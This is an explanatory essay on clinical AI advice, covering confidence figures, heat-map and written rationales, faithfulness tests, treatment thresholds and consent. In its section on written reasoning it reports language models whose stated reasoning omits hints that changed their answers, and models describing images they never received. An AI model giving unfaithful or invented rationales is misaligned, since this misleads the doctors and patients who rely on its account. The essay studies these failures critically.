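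Even a real override rate of 1.7 percent would be little help in judging safety, because the same rate can leave very different numbers of errors uncorrected. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 97 percent confidence and doctors override 17 of them. If the confidence figure is accurate, 30 answers are wrong, and doctors accept at least 13 of those even if every override is justified. If the system is right only 85 percent of the time, 150 answers are wrong and doctors accept at least 133 of them.

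A doctor and a system may agree because the system is good, because the doctor no longer checks its advice, or because a chatbot is repeating what the doctor told it. To tell these apart, a hospital has to find out what was actually wrong with the patients, including those on whom the doctor and the system agreed. Knowing what the doctor thought before seeing the advice also helps, because without it the hospital can't count how often the advice corrected or caused a mistake.

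## Does a stated rationale make the advice safer?

A rationale is the reason a system gives for its answer. A doctor can check it against the patient's image or record, which is impossible with a confidence figure alone, such as 97%. If the reason is false, the doctor has grounds to doubt the answer. But a plausible rationale can make a wrong answer more convincing, and it may not describe how the system reached the answer.

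### Kinds of rationale

Heat maps are the most common kind of rationale in medical imaging. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed rationales. Twenty of the studies used a heat-map method called Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM uses the network's internal features, each with a coarse map of where it appears in the image. It calculates how much a small increase in each feature would raise the score for the diagnosis, multiplies the feature's map by that amount, and adds the maps together. The result is a coloured overlay showing which areas raised the score.

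Other programs retrieve similar cases, which are past images with known diagnoses that the doctor can compare with the new one.

Feature weights are more common for models that use lab results and other records. A method called SHAP divides a prediction among the features by a rule from game theory. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of infection at 10 percent with no information about the patient, 30 percent given only a fever, 20 percent given only a high white-cell count, and 60 percent given both. Adding the fever first raises the estimate by 20 points, and adding it second raises it by 40, so its weight is the average, 30. The white-cell count raises the estimate by 10 or 30 points, so its weight is 20. The two weights and the initial 10 percent add up to the final 60 percent. These weights describe the model's arithmetic, which may be medically wrong. For a model that had learned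 that asthma protects against death from pneumonia, SHAP could correctly give asthma a negative weight.

Language models produce rationales in words, such as a differential diagnosis with a short justification for each disease, or step-by-step reasoning from the findings to a single diagnosis.

### Heat maps and biased advice

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether heat maps keep clinicians from being misled by a faulty model. The 457 participants were hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's respiratory failure. After two cases without AI, they saw predictions from a standard model in three cases and from a deliberately biased model in three others. About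 half of the participants also saw heat maps.

*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith) describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The model's heat maps highlighted irrelevant features such as low bone density, which was a clue to the fault.

| Change from the 73.0% baseline accuracy | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
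|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

With the biased model, the heat maps helped by about 2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better, so the true benefit may be larger. Even with a 7.2-point benefit, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI.

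A clinician has to recognise that the map shows the model's reason, and that bone density is a bad reason to diagnose pneumonia. Many participants may not have been looking for such a fault. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that two thirds did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patient demographics.

Physicians may also rely too heavily on AI that points to a specific area of an X-ray, as they appeared to do in a study described in *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions*, a 2024 press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

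### An invented test result

Training in AI does not fully protect doctors either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output. In the trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of them, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

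Bihorac describes one of these cases, in which a 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids and weakness that grew worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease that disrupts signals from nerves to muscles. The altered recommendation gave the diagnosis as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, although the case did not include one.

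Physicians whose recommendations included errors scored 73.3 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those with the original recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points, but half of the first group's recommendations were sound, so the difference on the three faulty cases was presumably about twice as large. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* adds that about 70 percent of the participants consulted ChatGPT, so the average includes people who may never have seen the errors.

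The trial shows that trained physicians can follow a wrong recommendation even if part of its rationale is easy to disprove. It cannot show whether the rationale made things worse, because no group saw the wrong diagnoses without one. Bihorac points out that it also doesn't show how much the course helped, because everyone took it.

### Written reasoning compared with a bare diagnosis

A larger experiment seems to point the other way. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image per case. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a diagnosis alone, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step reasoning.

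Radiologists who saw the AI's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. The lists improved accuracy by 2.5 points over no AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

Part of the advantage of written reasoning came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 percent of the cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 percent when it gave only a diagnosis. That difference could account for up to 5 points of the 7.2-point advantage.

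After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists' odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with written reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. But when they kept only the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, the reasoning had no significant effect. Radiologists in those cases were right 94 percent of the time with reasoning, 96 percent with a list and 90 percent with a bare diagnosis. This second analysis leaves out the cases in which the format might have mattered most, so it does not disprove a benefit.

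GPT-4's written reasoning mainly made radiologists more willing to accept correct advice. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, they followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with written reasoning and 30.6 percent of the time with a bare diagnosis. These figures give little support to the study's claim that the benefit came from radiologists being better at spotting GPT-4's mistakes.

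Radiologists given the lists did much worse on this measure, following a wrong first choice in 80 percent of such cases. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five options looks complete and discourages people from thinking of a sixth. This fits the Japanese experiment described earlier, in which doctors seldom noticed that the right diagnosis was missing from a list of ten.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong answers

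Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital studied the quality of the rationale itself. Ten readers assessed 100 chest imaging cases with help from a language model, according to AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration*. In one arrangement, GPT-5 received radiologists' descriptions of the images and was right in 76 percent of the cases. In the other, GPT-4o received the images themselves and was right in 27 percent.

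A better rationale made readers less likely to reject a right suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) but more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, a benign-sounding but potentially serious growth. The model wrongly suggested synovial sarcoma, and its rationale described a well-defined nodule that took up contrast agent strongly and unevenly. The rationale scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis.

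The balance between these two effects depends on the model's accuracy. Suppose readers would otherwise reject 30 percent of right suggestions and accept 30 percent of wrong ones. Under the odds ratios, they would reject about 25 percent of right suggestions and accept about 42 percent of wrong ones. In 100 cases with the more accurate model, readers would accept about four more right suggestions and three more wrong ones. With the less accurate model, they would accept one more right suggestion and nine more wrong ones.

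Readers with more expertise had roughly half the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion (odds ratio 0.54), but with only ten readers, the effect of expertise is hard to separate from other differences between them.

### Lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the study of nearly 800 people mentioned earlier, compared several kinds of rationale. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026. The researchers asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten photographs and wrong about two. Everyone saw its answer and confidence figure, and some also saw a rationale.

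| Change in lay people's accuracy | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence figure only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| With similar cases | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Written explanations helped most overall because the AI was usually right. Compared with the answer alone, they added 4.8 points when it was right and subtracted 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would do more harm than good when the AI was right less than about 58 percent of the time.

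The researchers also gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses for a photograph of a skin condition. Their first choice was right in 11.5 percent of cases without AI. Accuracy rose by 25.8 percentage points with the AI's answer alone and by 17.7 points with a written explanation, but the difference between the gains was not statistically significant.

When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy barely changed. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe) reports the researchers' interpretation that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a lay person uses the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but physicians who are right only 11.5 percent of the time can't become much less accurate. If a physician switched from one wrong diagnosis to a different wrong one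 suggested by the AI, the accuracy figure would not change.

Medical students did the same task and deferred to the AI more often than the physicians, which is somewhat better evidence that experience helps. But Xu and colleagues counted participants as deferential if they never got a case right when the AI was wrong. Someone who ignored the AI and had an 11.5 percent chance of solving each case would miss both of two such cases 78 percent of the time, and would then be counted as deferential.

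The written explanations had one clearer benefit for physicians, whose confidence correlated better with their accuracy (0.49 with these explanations, 0.08 without AI). The share of deferential physicians was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI's answer and written explanation before rather than after making their own diagnosis.

### Why the trials disagree

The trials' results differ partly because the trials made different comparisons. The 12.2-point gain that Spitzer and colleagues found includes the benefit of seeing GPT-4's diagnosis as well as its reasoning. The trial in Pakistan compared flawed recommendations with sound ones. The table shows the effect of adding a rationale to an answer in the three studies that tested this directly.

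| Participants and rationale | When the advice was sound | When the advice was faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians, heat map | Accuracy 1.5 points higher | Accuracy about 2 points higher, not significant |
| Radiologists, written reasoning | Followed it slightly more often | Followed it about as often |
| Radiologists, list of diagnoses | Followed it slightly less often | Followed it far more often |
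| Lay people, written explanation | Accuracy 4.8 points higher | Accuracy 6.5 points lower |

A study that tests only correct advice can make a rationale look safer than it is. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but all the advice in the experiment was correct. The paper acknowledges that wrong advice could impair performance.

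Whether a rationale helps also depends on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public either visual puzzles or verbal logic questions, with help from an AI that was right 60 percent of the time. On the logic questions, participants corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's mistakes when they saw its written reasoning and 27.5 percent when they saw only its answer. Participants who saw the reasoning were right 72.5 percent of the time, more often than the AI. On the visual puzzles, written reasoning did not improve accuracy, and participants who saw it corrected only 16 percent of the AI's mistakes.

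A reader can check a verbal argument from the words alone, but to check a statement about a picture, such as "the border is irregular", they must be able to judge the picture independently. This may explain why written explanations gave Xu and colleagues' lay participants so little protection. The comparison with medicine is imperfect, because a radiologist has skills that a person solving an unfamiliar puzzle does not.

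Explanations designed for dermatologists have had better results. Dermatologist-like explainable AI explains its predictions using dermatologists' own criteria and points to precise locations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023), the system increased clinicians' trust and confidence but did not significantly improve their accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 participants were significantly more accurate with explanations than with the AI's predictions alone.

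### The wider evidence from medical imaging

Ud Din and colleagues' review suggests that clinicians' opinions of rationales are a poor guide to safety. Of the 33 studies that explicitly measured trust, 24 found that it was greater with rationales. Of the 22 that explicitly measured perceived usefulness, 20 found that clinicians considered the rationales useful. Only six studies explicitly tested whether rationales made clinicians less likely to accept wrong advice. Two found a benefit, two found harm, one had mixed results and one found no effect.

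The two successes used designs meant to slow clinicians down or present contrasting explanations. In one of the harmful cases, clinicians accepted 86 percent of the wrong predictions. In the other, which involved 28 clinicians diagnosing breast cancer, more detailed explanations were harder to understand and made diagnoses less accurate.

The review's count of studies with better diagnoses, 23 of 34, also calls for caution, because it includes an experiment in which nearly all of the gain came from the AI's predictions. In that experiment, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 percent with the predictions and then to 88.5 percent with heat maps, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

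Evidence from actual care is scarce. Only one of the review's stronger studies was a real-time deployment, in which 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps and did not change their diagnoses. Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight of the 51 studies as having a low risk of bias, and about two thirds of the studies involved ten or fewer clinicians.

### Testing whether a heat map is faithful

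A rationale is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. A rationale can be plausible without being faithful. For example, a radiologist may agree with a heat map because it highlights the diseased area, even if the network relied on something in that area other than the disease.

Researchers can test the map by covering the highlighted area and running the network again. If the map correctly shows which area the network relied on, the score should fall more than when they cover an area of the same size elsewhere.

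A second test replaces the network's learned settings with random ones. This removes whatever the network learned about disease, so a faithful map should change completely. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. Grad-CAM passed, but some other methods, including guided backpropagation, produced much the same map with random settings. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the picture, which can look convincing because organs and tumours have edges.

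Researchers can also build a network with a known fault and check whether the map reveals it, much as Jabbour and colleagues did with their biased models. Even a map that passes this test shows only a location. A chest drain lies in the same part of the chest as the pneumothorax it treats, so a bright patch there could mean the network had found the disease or only the tube. The radiologist would probably assume it had found the disease.

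Similar cases can also mislead if they are chosen to match the AI's prediction. Xu and colleagues' program retrieved only images with the same label as that prediction. If the AI called a harmless mole a melanoma, the participant saw only melanomas, even if many harmless moles looked more like it. A program that retrieved the closest images regardless of diagnosis could reveal that they conflicted with the AI's prediction.

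### What written reasoning leaves out

The model that writes a rationale may not be the one that made the diagnosis. In Xu and colleagues' study, image networks classified the skin photographs, and GPT-4V then wrote explanations for their answers. In one case, a network mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V explained the diagnosis by saying that the mole's two halves did not match. That may have described the mole fairly, but GPT-4V could not report what the network had based its answer on.

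When the same language model writes the reasoning and then the answer, the reasoning can affect the answer because the model generates each new word from the text so far. The reasoning may still be incomplete. Researchers can test this by adding a hint to a question and looking for cases where the hint changes the answer but the reasoning does not mention it. In those cases, the reasoning has left out something that affected the answer.

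In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models acknowledge the hints they use to answer general multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39 percent. Both models have since been superseded, and a hint is not a medical finding. But many things in a consultation could act as hints, such as a previous doctor's suspicion or the patient's insurance status.

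RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs* describes evidence that the way a radiology exam question is framed can lead language models to answer it incorrectly. A doctor reading the answer would need to know whether the framing had influenced it, and the model's reasoning might not mention this. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) warns that a model could give a clinically appropriate explanation for every patient while its recommendations as a whole varied with insurance status or postcode. A hospital could discover this only by comparing recommendations across many patients. The article is a commentary and doesn't measure how often this happens.

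Asadi and colleagues' 2026 tests, described earlier, provide more direct evidence that models can write rationales with no basis in the image. Leading models described in detail medical images they had never received. A doctor who had the image could compare it with the description, but even a description that happened to fit would not be the reason for the diagnosis.

In some of Spitzer and colleagues' cases, GPT-4's diagnosis was right but its written reasoning was wrong. The radiologists followed the diagnosis in these cases 94 percent of the time, slightly more often than when the reasoning was also right. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images and paid little attention to the reasoning.

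### Models that are interpretable by design

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that hospitals should avoid the problem of unfaithful explanations by using models that people can understand directly. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), she points out that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model perfectly, because one that did could replace the model. If the explanation matches the model's behaviour for 90 percent of patients, it is wrong about the other 10 percent, and a doctor doesn't know which patients those are.

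An interpretable model, such as the additive pneumonia model described earlier, has no such gap because its rationale is the calculation itself. For images, a concept bottleneck model first estimates whether findings that doctors recognise are present, then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. If it reports an irregular border that the doctor cannot see, the doctor can change that entry and get a new result. A prototype network instead compares parts of the new image with parts of training images and adds up the similarities.

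Rudin calls the widely assumed trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, especially for tables of meaningful measurements such as age and lab results. The pneumonia study offers limited support for this. The case is weaker for images, where the developer has to choose the concepts in advance and may leave out a pattern that matters.

If an interpretable model is less accurate than a complex one, better oversight has to make up the difference. If the complex model made 90 errors in 1,000 patients and the interpretable one made 120, doctors would have to catch at least 30 more errors with the interpretable model to do as well. They might manage this if its errors were easy to see, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. Ud Din and colleagues cite a trial of a prototype network in which rationales made clinicians more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when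 it was wrong. Even a rationale that is part of the model's real calculation can therefore persuade people to accept a mistake.

The doctor may also be able to see only part of the calculation. A concept bottleneck model still needs a neural network to find each concept, and that network could learn to report "air around the lung" whenever the image shows a chest drain. It could then miss the air in an untreated patient, who has no drain, and the doctor could catch the error only by examining the image for that finding. Developers of a general chatbot cannot list all the relevant concepts beforehand, because users may ask about any disease.

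Interpretable models have a stronger advantage before anyone uses them on patients, because a developer who finds that asthma lowers the predicted risk can correct the model once for every patient. With heat maps, a doctor has to notice the fault in each case.

### Claims that a doctor can check

A rationale is most useful when it contains specific claims that a doctor can check without relying on the AI. To check the invented electromyogram, for example, the physicians only had to look for the test in the case notes. It is harder to check whether a mole's border is irregular, and impossible to tell from the text whether the border led the model to its answer.

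A doctor learns more about whether an answer is right from finding a false claim in its rationale than from finding none. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 97 percent confidence and 970 are right. A doctor who checks every rationale finds a false claim in 5 percent of the rationales for right answers and 40 percent of the rationales for wrong answers. The chance that an answer is wrong then rises from 3 percent to about 20 percent if its rationale contains a false claim, and falls only to about 2 percent if it doesn't.

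| Result of the check | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No false claim found | 921.5 | 18 | 98% |
| False claim found | 48.5 | 12 | 80% |

Passing the check raises the chance that the answer is right by only one percentage point, and 18 of the 30 wrong answers pass. The readers who accepted synovial sarcoma could have confirmed a well-defined nodule and still had the wrong diagnosis. A failed check lowers the chance that the answer is right to 80 percent, which is a good reason to examine the patient again but not to assume the diagnosis is wrong.

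## When is it defensible to act on a recommendation that gives no reason?

A doctor who receives an AI diagnosis with 97% confidence and no rationale still has to decide whether to treat. If the figure is accurate and the doctor knows how much good or harm the treatment would do, the doctor can calculate whether to treat, and a rationale adds nothing to that decision. Many objections to acting on such a figure are doubts about whether those two conditions hold. Others, such as the patient's claim to an explanation, would apply even if both conditions held.

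### The treatment threshold

Let B be the benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H the harm of treating one who does not. Both are compared with no treatment and measured in the same units. If the probability of disease is p, the average result of treating is:

average benefit = p × B − (1 − p) × H

This is above zero when:

p > H / (H + B)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. If a treatment does nine times as much harm to a healthy patient as good to an ill one, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90 percent. Among 100 patients who each have a 97 percent chance of disease, treatment brings 97 units of benefit and 27 of harm, a net gain of 70. In the general hospital described earlier, the same displayed figure meant a true chance of 70 percent. Treating 100 of those patients brings 70 units of benefit and 270 of harm, a net loss of 200.

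The same error may not matter when the threshold for acting is low. Doctors who recommend more extensive surgery for an ovarian tumour once the risk of cancer reaches 10 percent are in effect treating the surgery's benefit to a woman with cancer as nine times its harm to a woman without cancer. Risks of 70 and 97 percent are both far above that threshold.

A low threshold also limits what a doctor can conclude from a reassuring answer. If a program is 97 percent confident that a patient is healthy, there is still a 3 percent chance of disease. For a dangerous disease with a safe treatment, the threshold for treatment might be 1 percent, in which case the doctor should treat.

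Doctors rarely know H and B exactly, but they can check whether the uncertainty changes the decision. If the harm is between 4 and 19 times the benefit, the threshold is between 80 and 95 percent. A true probability of 97 percent exceeds the threshold anywhere in that range, but at 85 percent the decision depends on the exact ratio of harm to benefit. The benefit may also be smaller for the cases an AI finds than for the patients in the treatment's original trials, because software can detect disease so slight that it would have done little harm.

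### Treatments that nobody can explain

The formula doesn't include a reason, and doctors often use treatments they can't explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for more than half a century, and researchers still can't say why it helps. A plausible explanation can also mislead. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer on the theory that removing as much tissue as possible would stop the cancer from returning, and many women had the operation before clinical trials showed that the theory was false.

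Defenders of unexplained AI conclude that hospitals should prioritise careful testing over explanation. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) cites a related argument by the philosophers Durán and Jongsma (2021). They argue that a doctor can be justified in believing a system's output because of indicators of its reliability, which people can assess without knowing how the algorithm works. But they also say that diagnosis and treatment require someone to weigh risks. A doctor with good grounds to believe a figure may therefore still need further grounds to act on it.

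The comparison with lithium is imperfect, because a doctor who gets an unexplained AI recommendation doesn't know which facts about the patient produced it. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but does know what kind of patients took part in the trials and can see whether this patient resembles them. A trial of following the AI's recommendations could partly solve this problem, since doctors would then know who took part and how they fared, much as they do with lithium. But lithium doesn't change, whereas a vendor can replace the model inside a product, and the old trial may not apply to the new model.

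Some defenders go further and call a general preference for simpler, more interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice", since patients may die from the less accurate system's extra mistakes. In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) reply that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, because accuracy helps patients only if clinicians use the system. Suppose doctors alone are right for 80 percent of patients. If they adopt the answers of a 90 percent accurate black box for three patients in ten, they will be right 83 percent of the time. If they adopt the answers of an 87 percent accurate interpretable system for seven in ten, they will be right about 85 percent of the time.

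This reply depends on how clinicians behave, and their preference for rationales could be a mistake. In the imaging studies described earlier, rationales often increased clinicians' trust without making them better at rejecting wrong advice. If clinicians would use the black box more after seeing good test results, the hospital should show them those results.

In a 2025 review of the arguments for and against explainability, Blackman finds a compelling case against black-box algorithms that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations. That distinction makes sense if clinicians can still catch some errors, though the earlier experiments suggest that they miss many.

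### MAI-DxO

The accuracy argument becomes stronger as AI improves, and some of the most striking results come from the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), software that directs a language model through a diagnosis step by step. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. One model plays five roles. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases, with a probability for each, and the second picks the tests that would best distinguish them. The third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little, and the fifth checks the others' work for consistency. After a debate among these roles, the system asks a question, orders tests or, if it is certain enough, commits to a diagnosis.

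Nori and colleagues tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about the patient. A second language model, the gatekeeper, had the full case file and revealed a finding only when asked for it. A third model graded the final diagnosis.

In October 2026 Microsoft published newer results in *Science*, with a second set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main figures.

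| | MAI-DxO | Physicians with textbooks and the internet | Physicians without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex journal cases | 83% | 36% | 22% |

MAI-DxO scored 80 percent on the emergency cases, and physicians scored 47 percent. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 performed best of the models Microsoft tried, and that much of the improvement came from the underlying models rather than the way MAI-DxO directs them.

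If a hospital could expect a gap of this size with its own patients, it would miss many correct diagnoses by refusing to use the system because it was hard to explain. But the gap would probably be smaller. The physicians were generalists working alone, while in practice specialists or teams would handle the journal's cases. The published cases may also have been in the newer models' training data. When a doctor or an AI asked for a test that the original case did not include, the gatekeeper made up a result consistent with the rest of the case. This avoids giving hints, and physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found none that gave away the diagnosis. But invented results probably mislead less often than real ones.

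All of the journal's cases also involve a disease that someone eventually identified. They can't show how often the system would diagnose and treat a healthy person, so they give no estimate of the harm that the treatment threshold depends on. EconoTimes notes that the simulation did not establish the quality of treatment or patient outcomes.

An accuracy of 83 percent is an average over the whole benchmark, but a doctor needs the probability that the diagnosis is right for one patient. The published results would support acting on MAI-DxO's confidence only if they showed that its answers were right more often when its confidence was higher. MAI-DxO is also an imperfect example of a system that gives no reason, because a doctor could read the record of its questions, tests and debate, although that record may not show everything that influenced the answer.

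Evidence from real patients points in the same direction but is more modest. Smithsonian Magazine reports on a study that used the records of 76 emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. An AI gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67 percent of cases, compared with 50 and 55 percent for two physicians. The AI's lead over the better physician was about nine patients, and the experiment did not affect anyone's care. Microsoft plans to test MAI-DxO at the same hospital. According to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026), the study will examine how well the system triages patients in emergency waiting rooms.

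### Combining the figure with other evidence

A doctor usually knows things about the patient besides the AI's figure, and without a rationale it is hard to know how to combine them. Suppose an AI gives an 80 percent chance of a disease, and the doctor notices a sign that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in patients without it. An 80 percent chance means odds of 4 to 1. If the AI did not use the sign, the doctor should multiply those odds by 4:

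4 × 4 = 16, and 16 / (16 + 1) = 94 percent

If the AI did use the evidence, its effect is already in the figure, and the chance is still 80 percent. Multiplying again would count the evidence twice. At a treatment threshold of 90 percent, the doctor should treat only if the AI did not use the evidence, which the doctor cannot tell from the 80 percent figure alone.

A list of the system's inputs sometimes helps. A program that receives only an X-ray can't have used the patient's temperature, but it may have used a shadow on the lung that tends to accompany a fever. In that case, the fever raises the odds by less than its usual factor of 4, and the right probability is somewhere between 80 and 94 percent.

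The hospital could find the answer without a rationale by looking up past patients who had both the sign and a figure near 80 percent, and counting how many were ill. A hundred such patients would usually be enough to distinguish 80 percent from 94. This works well for common signs that staff record consistently. It doesn't help when a doctor notices something unusual during a consultation, which is often what the doctor can add to the AI's assessment.

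A rationale can show a doctor whether a system used a particular sign only if it accurately reflects how the system reached its recommendation. Feature weights can show whether a risk model used the patient's fever, but a chatbot's written reasoning is a poor guide to which signs affected its answer. The doctor could mention the sign and ask again, but the chatbot may then just repeat the doctor's suspicion.

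### Errors outside the tested range

A doctor also can't tell from a confidence figure whether a patient is unlike those used to test the system. The system may be wrong far more often for a small group, such as the lung surgery patients in the earlier example, without much effect on its overall accuracy.

A plain description of the patients, scanners and symptoms in a system's tests may help a doctor more than a rationale would, because the doctor can use it to see when a patient with an unusual history falls outside those tests. Critics say a rationale would also give the doctor a chance to notice such a patient, but defenders reply that it seldom does in practice. Even when heat maps pointed to irrelevant features such as bone density, most of the harm from biased advice remained.

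The objection is stronger as an argument about what hospitals should buy. Experts can correct faults like the asthma pattern in an interpretable model before anyone uses it, so a hospital has a reason to buy one even if its doctors never look at a rationale.

### Consent and contestability

Patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, and some ethicists argue that they can't give informed consent if their doctor can't explain the diagnosis. An explanation can help a patient accept bad news, choose between treatments and put up with side effects. A doctor who can only say that the computer is 97 percent sure may seem dismissive to a patient who wants to understand what is wrong.

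Consent doesn't require a full account of how doctors know something. A patient can agree to an operation after a blood test without learning the chemistry of the test. The patient needs to know how likely the disease is, what treatment might do, and what the alternatives are. An accurate confidence figure from the AI gives the first, and the doctor can explain the others. The doctor can often point to other evidence for the diagnosis as well. If the AI's figure is the only evidence, the patient should know that, and how accurate the AI's figures have been for similar patients.

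Contesting a decision is harder when the AI gives no reason, because a patient who thinks it is wrong can't point to the faulty step. If the record wrongly lists the patient as a smoker, for example, the patient would not know that this raised the estimated risk of lung cancer. The hospital can still show the patient the data that went into the system, correct any mistakes and run it again. It can also offer an assessment by a doctor who has not seen the AI's answer. None of this would help a patient whose data were correct but whose risk the model had misjudged. For that patient, an independent test would be more useful than an argument about the model.

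Patients with a very poor outlook and no good options left may reasonably accept an unexplained recommendation, much as some accept experimental drugs. The threshold for acting is lower for them because the possible benefit is larger relative to the harm. But a treatment can still harm them, for instance by spoiling the time they have left, so the decision has to be theirs.

### Values inside a recommendation

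A recommendation to treat is less informative than "40 percent chance of disease" because it combines a probability with a judgement about benefit and harm. If a developer considers an unnecessary operation a ninth as harmful as a necessary one is beneficial, the developer will set the threshold for surgery at 10 percent, and the system will recommend surgery to a patient with a 40 percent chance of disease. But a patient who dreads surgery and gives the harm and the benefit equal weight has a threshold of 50 percent and should decline. If the screen shows only the recommendation, neither the patient nor the doctor can see that they disagree with the developer about values rather than the disease.

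Pozzi and colleagues give a more detailed example. A 75-year-old with chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut arrives at an emergency department with sudden breathlessness and mild chest pain. A CT scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, in a minor artery. An imaginary AI called PE-TER recommends a full dose of a blood thinner. Dr Parker would rather watch the patient closely and give no drug.

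Both options are cautious, since PE-TER's recommendation reduces the risk from the clot and Dr Parker's plan reduces the risk of bleeding. The patient has also told the doctor about bad experiences with blood thinners. PE-TER and Dr Parker agree about the diagnosis, so even a perfectly calibrated 97 percent for "pulmonary embolism" would not settle what to do.

The simplest remedy is for the system to report probabilities, including the chances of bleeding and of a dangerous clot, and leave the threshold for acting to the doctor and patient. That removes the most important hidden judgement, but somebody still chose which outcomes to predict and how to define them. A system that predicts only survival, for example, leaves out pain and independence, which may matter more to the patient.

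### Responsibility

If an unexplained recommendation harms a patient, it may be unclear who should answer for it. The doctor made the final decision but could not examine the model's reasoning, and the developer never saw the patient. Pozzi and colleagues point out that clinicians have to be able to tell patients why they chose a treatment, which makes it difficult to treat an AI as just another expert.

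A doctor can justify acting on a figure without knowing the reason behind it. "Of the last 1,000 patients like you with this result, 970 had the disease" is a sound justification, if it is true. A fair division of responsibility might be for the vendor to answer for the model and its published tests, the hospital for checking it on local patients, and the doctor for deciding whether it suits this patient. This works only if all three have done their part, so a doctor who doesn't know whether the hospital ever checked the figure can't offer this justification.

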